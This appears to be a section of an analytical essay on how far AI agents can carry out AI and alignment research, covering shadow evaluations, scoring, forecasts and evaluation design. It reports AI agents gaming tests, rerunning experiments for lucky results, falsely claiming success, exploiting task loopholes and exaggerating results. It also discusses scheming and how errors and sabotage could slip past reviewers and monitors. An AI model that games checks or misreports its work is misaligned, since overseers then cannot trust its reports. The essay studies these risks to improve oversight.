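Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that no program could score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent, and asked original authors to review the result as if for a leading conference. One question was how language models' personas are structured and can be controlled, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table has changed from what a model was built to handle.

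The human authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs. People intervened three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a clearer rewrite.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU setups. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a survey question beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

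The agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon when they had problems. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing in a paper that no detector of the intended kind could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

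The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although Sol spent all its money in just over two days.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases probably did not decide the outcome, because both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit and failed their own AI reviews. The study covered only two questions, which is a more serious limitation. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Fable 5, because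 Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered its score in Epoch's experiment.

### Who did what in the four studies

| Study | Who chose the question | Where the ideas came from | Who or what judged the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | People | Agents, within directions that people assigned | A program that held the correct labels | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for people |
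| Chen and colleagues | People | Agents, mostly adapting published methods | Benchmarks, including hidden ones, and AI audits | Beat the best human idea on seven failures out of seven |
| Owen and Bye | People | Agents, mostly adapting known methods | A program, with people checking the claims | 15% of the human method's gain for one model, no improvement for the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | Agents | Authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |

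People chose the question in every study, as they did in the mathematics tests. The agents did nearly all the execution, so their share, measured by labour, would be close to 100% even for the two rejected papers. The studies differed most in whether an agent could tell, while it was working, that it had a good answer.

### How a fixed score raises the AI's apparent share

Suppose an agent can think of 150 methods, each with an independent 2% chance of working. If a program can reliably test whether a method works, the agent can try them all and keep one that does. Its chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. If the agent has no way to tell which methods work, it has to pick one, and its chance is 2%.

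The agent supplies every idea and writes all the code in both cases, but the scoring program, which people built, raised the chance of success by 93 percentage points. If those people would have achieved nothing without the agent, the Shapley value gives the agent 48.5 of the 95 points and gives them 46.5. When the score is fixed, a large human contribution can thus be easy to overlook, because people finish making the score before the agent starts.

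Chen and colleagues found some direct evidence that this contribution matters. When their agents optimized for a single benchmark instead of several, the resulting methods did not generalize. Somebody had to choose a varied set of benchmarks, read examples from each and discard those that measured the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

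A score is not enough by itself, since the agents in Epoch's experiment had one and still failed. If none of an agent's ideas is good enough, a scoring program can only show that they fall short. Agents can also try to raise the score without improving their methods. In all three studies with a numerical score, agents reran methods to get lucky results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of this kind, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because their agents had no numerical score to raise, but with so few runs it could also be a coincidence.

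AI reviewers might eventually score research that has no other score. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were mostly right to reject the drafts, but both drafts were poor, so nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have recognised a good one.

A score also doesn't distinguish a new idea from a careful refinement that produces the same gain. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes an AI system that made a piece of GPU code over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Muon, a new optimization method that people developed while competing to train a small language model quickly, cut the training time by a similar 21% but required more original research.

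### Newer tests

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark released in November that leaves more of the judgement to the agent. It has 25 machine-learning research challenges, and agents get 12 hours and powerful GPUs to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. This fits the results of the shadow evaluations, though a target set by the benchmark's developers is harder to interpret than an expert review.

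Newer models can do very well on tasks with a fixed score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares how well three models can modify a small image-recognition program so that it trains to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable 5 beat the previous record and was the most likely of the three to exploit loopholes in the task.

A fixed score can also help measure how much AI helps people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the recruitment problem that spoiled METR's second trial of software developers.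 But the 1.8 is the speed-up from using a newer model instead of an older one, so it can't be compared with estimates of the speed-up from using AI instead of working without it.

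## What the evidence means for forecasts of automated alignment research

Three days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Snider (2026) described a common argument in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*: models that make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, so very powerful systems will arrive quickly and current alignment methods will probably fail. Snider accepts the first half of this argument but not its pessimistic conclusion, partly because superhuman research ability has arrived before AI systems can act with broad autonomy in the world.

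That order of events is more reassuring if the research ability extends to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as intended. The hopeful inference is that because AI contributes heavily to mathematics, it will soon contribute as heavily to alignment research. This assumes that the two fields involve similar tasks, that people can check alignment results as easily as mathematical ones, and that research goes much faster when an AI does a large share of the work.

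### Whether the tasks are alike

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that five properties determine how soon AI automates a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. Africa uses these properties to sort alignment research into four kinds.

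| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running standard tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Improving quickly, with no barrier likely soon |
| Formalization | Turning a vague worry about deception into something testable | Perhaps twice as fast with AI, but no sudden change within 18 months |
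| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Most of the mathematical results belong in the first two rows, because people had already posed precise questions. Alignment researchers often lack a precise question, and those working on three of the five research agendas on Africa's team reported that they had not found the right question. A proof of a famous conjecture therefore provides little evidence about the third and fourth rows.

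Africa also guessed that automation of well-specified mathematics would lag behind that of experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months. By the end of the year, mathematics seemed, if anything, to be ahead. Guesses about which field AI will automate first can easily be wrong, and inferring from mathematics to alignment involves the same kind of guess.

Some alignment research is mathematics, and the inference is much stronger there. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the AI safety startup Resolution formalized the resolution of singularities, a result from geometry, in Lean. The company wants to study how the geometry of a model's training affects how the model generalizes. A researcher and some agents first wrote a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan divided into small steps. One agent then directed others in carrying it out. The work took about a week,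 cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, which the company has used to extend part of its theory.

The detailed plan closely followed published mathematics, so the project is better evidence about execution than about new ideas. Somebody also has to judge whether the theory's assumptions fit a real language model, and Lean can't check that.

### Research that people can test

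In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they only need to see whether a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text, went up. In what he calls normal science, they have to judge whether an experiment was useful and how to interpret it, but they can test the interpretation's predictions or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can only evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it.

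Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from normal science by whether people can test the claims, not by how original the thinking is. He does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could test its predictions. He places most work on how models behave, and on what happens inside them, in normal science. Overall safety strategies are more conceptual, as are theories of dangers that nobody can yet test for.

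Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, and most of his hope rests on the empirical part. People have a good record of judging normal science. Alignment researchers also have better experimental access than most biologists, because they can rerun a model quickly and read or change anything inside it. Companies that want AI to cure diseases will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. The first goal is only an AI as good as the best human researchers, so reviewers would be judging work much like a colleague's.

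Automated experiments could then help with the conceptual part. Researchers could insert deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure how often AI reviewers catch them. They could also ask AI systems to forecast the future of a simulated society, then run the simulation to see which forecasts were right.

A critic of this division might object that ordinary experiments also depend on ideas that nobody is testing. Suppose one method finds that the brain reabsorbs a chemical messenger in about 1 millisecond, another finds about 10, and repeating the experiments confirms both numbers. One method may be measuring a different process, which is how quickly the chemical clears the gap between cells. Carlsmith answers that experiments could test this explanation once somebody proposed it.

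That answer is right, but somebody has to propose the explanation first. People can usually check whether a missing idea matters once an AI reviewer points it out, but they have no similar way to check a report that nothing is missing.

### How errors could add up

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what could happen when decisions about releasing a model depend on research like this. They imagine a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. This work produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of their own. If the risk looks low enough, the new agents are deployed and help assess their successors.

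Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the research:

1. Nobody can safely give a powerful system real opportunities to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal.
2. Human judgement is unreliable on such questions. Training agents to win human approval therefore removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
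3. The remaining errors are likely to be correlated, because the agents share training data, the human reviewers share biases and the papers share methods.
4. Other sciences correct such errors over time, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

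The third step can mislead even a careful reader of correct papers. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that an agent is scheming, then reads ten papers whose results are each three times as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰ (59,049) to 1, so the chance of scheming is below 0.002%. But suppose all ten papers assume the same theory of how agents work, and there remains a 20% chance that this theory is wrong, in which case the results are not evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then at least 20% × 50%, or 10%.

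AI agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested.

There is some evidence for the second step. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, but the agents in Epoch AI's later experiment also exaggerated what they had achieved. However, somebody caught all of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how many errors reviewers miss, so their claim that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones is still a prediction.

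They see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't. But this is hard to confirm when people can't judge those tasks. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Existing methods for this don't have a good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated, as in the example of the ten papers.

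### Whether alignment research is unusually hard to judge

Research is hard to judge in other fields too. A company adjusting a model that designs drugs can't wait for a clinical trial to finish before each change. Even in work on making AI more capable, people can choose a benchmark that makes a method look good and learn only later that the method is useless in practice. Reviewers can judge whether an alignment paper is technically correct, and whether its method works under its stated assumptions, about as well as they could in other fields. Only the last step, deciding whether the work would keep a superintelligent system safe, is exceptionally difficult.

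If so, companies that want AI to do good research of any kind will have to teach it sound judgement without a perfect metric to train on. Alignment research would benefit from whatever methods they find.

This is a good reason to expect useful AI alignment researchers, but a weaker reason to trust their safety assessments, which depend on the exceptionally difficult step. Companies might also get what they want without learning to judge research well. For example, someone could ask an AI to make a billion dollars and reward it only after a year of checks for fraud. The person would not need to understand the AI's business plan, because a bad plan would eventually lose money. Much of the economy allows this kind of delayed reward, but it can't work for a safety assessment if the first sign of failure is that people have lost control of the system.

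### Share of the work and speed of research

The last premise fails in both directions. AI can do most of the work without making a field much faster. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for the results in the 372 papers OpenAI released in October. He expects new applications, some practical, if mathematicians come to understand the papers' ideas. Research that depends on this understanding can advance only as fast as people understand the papers, unless they leave the understanding and application to AI too.

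AI can also speed up research even if it is a poor researcher. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Paleka argues that companies can make large gains by shortening the time between having an idea and seeing whether it works. An AI can turn rough instructions into code, run the experiment, look for bugs, notice odd data and flag problems. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can train models on them directly because success is fairly clear.

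The two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations are therefore weak evidence against a large speed-up, since their agents did this kind of work well. Paleka's title goes slightly too far. Weak AI researchers do rule out the most extreme speed-ups under the speed-up formula, because people still have to choose the ideas and interpret the results.

For safety, the speed of alignment research relative to the rest of AI development matters more than its absolute speed. Suppose that without AI, researchers would need six years to solve an alignment problem, and developers would need eight years to build the system that requires the solution. If AI makes alignment research twice as fast and development four times as fast, the solution takes three years and the system takes two, so the solution comes a year too late. Chan and colleagues warn that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks,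 may not show whether automation favours capabilities over safety.

### Contribution as an input to forecasts

Forecasting models need a number for how much AI contributes to AI research. Two recent models use different numbers, and neither is well measured.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters, including f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, estimated in January 2026 that f was between 25% and 50%. Under the speed-up formula, research staff would then work 1.33 to 2 times as fast. He describes the parameter values as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around.

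In the model, f rises with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it:

f / (1 − f) = (E / H)^v

Here E is effective compute, H is the amount needed to automate half of the tasks, and v measures how quickly automation rises as E grows. In early 2026 E was growing about 13-fold a year, 5-fold from better software and 2.6-fold from more computing power. The table shows how long AI would take to automate 99% of tasks if that pace continued. Its rows cover Kwa's range for v, expressed as the growth in E that would raise f from 50% to 73%.

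| Growth in E needed to go from 50% to 73% | Years to 99%, starting from 25% | Years to 99%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 17-fold | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 67-fold | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Doubling AI's starting share from 25% to 50% brings the date forward by about seven months to two years. Moving from the bottom row to the top brings it forward by five or six years. In the full model, automation also speeds up research and the growth of computing power later slows, but Kwa's sensitivity analysis shows the same pattern: the starting share has only a modest effect, while v and the rate at which software improvements become harder to find matter most. The model's median forecast is 99% automation in 2032.

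The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers at leading AI companies. The group's August 2026 update includes a simple model of when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If U is the current speed-up, the model assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals until U reaches a target:

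months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target − 1) / (U − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, uses a doubling time of 5 months, a target of 20 and a current speed-up of 2. The table shows how the forecast changes if only the current speed-up changes.

| Current speed-up | Basis | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's second trial, new recruits | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR's second trial, returning developers | 33 | Spring 2029 |
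| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

Using a staff poll instead of a trial therefore shifts the milestone's forecast date by as much as two and a half years. METR thinks the trial's figures are probably too low, and the trial began a year before this forecast. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. His own estimate also draws on the Anthropic poll and a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research as a whole.

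The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Speed-ups reported by Anthropic staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the 1.25 is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from another survey, so some of the apparent growth may come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were averaged. The forecasters lengthened the two-month estimate to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 partly out of respect for colleagues' opinions. With a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5, the milestone would arrive in 15 months instead of 21.

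The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts before after revising its assumptions about AI's contribution. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than its previous model had. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The previous model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from intermediate systems. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

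Neither model has a separate input for alignment research. Coding could be fully automated on the forecast schedule while people still spent months debating whether a safety test measured the right thing. One of the August forecasters suggests that the AI's alignment and its ability to reason reliably might become the bottleneck for automating coding.

Better data would help more than a more elaborate forecasting model. Kokotajlo has wished for a good study of coding speed-ups to be run every six months, and Kwa suggests trials, transcripts of real work, and comparisons between older and newer AI models. METR's November pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is a start on such comparisons.

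### What an evaluation should record

Evaluators of automated alignment research should first record the hints people give the agents, including the wording of the question, the choice of measurements, any starting directions and advice during the run. In alignment, the most valuable hint may be a precise question. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project that they can't have seen in training, then comparing how agents and people continue the project. Evaluators could cut off some of the records before the researchers had settled on a precise question and others after, to test whether the agents can formulate one themselves.

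The record should also include every discarded run, including repeats of the same method, with the reason for discarding it. This matters even more when the output is a safety assessment, because a team that runs twenty tests and reports only the three reassuring ones could produce a misleading assessment without stating anything false.

Independent checks are harder to define because two AI reviewers built on the same model may miss the same mistakes. The record should therefore state which models, data and assumptions the reviewers share with the agents they review, and include an estimate of what the reviewers miss. To produce such an estimate, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. Suppose the first team hides 50 errors, and the second finds 40 of them along with 20 genuine errors. If both kinds are equally easy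 to find, there were about 25 genuine errors and about five remain. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that agents' own errors tend to be the ones people miss, more than five remain.

Finally, evaluators should follow up on the result. They could check after six months and again after a year whether other groups have reproduced it, whether a company has used it to train a released model, and whether anyone has found a defect. Chan and colleagues suggest separately tracking how long minor and serious defects take to discover. A long delay before anyone finds a serious defect would be direct evidence for the argument about undetected errors.

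*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies two gaps in such proposals. First, tests of oversight tend to measure whether automated monitors would catch sabotage, not whether the people involved understand the research. Evaluators could close this gap by asking the responsible researchers to explain a result and predict the outcome of a new experiment, both without AI help. Second, Anthropic already reports several measures of automation and oversight but has not proposed a level at which any of them would limit its use of AI in research. An AI company could set such limits before an evaluation begins, for example by agreeing not to rely on a safety assessment if reviewers miss more than one in ten planted errors.
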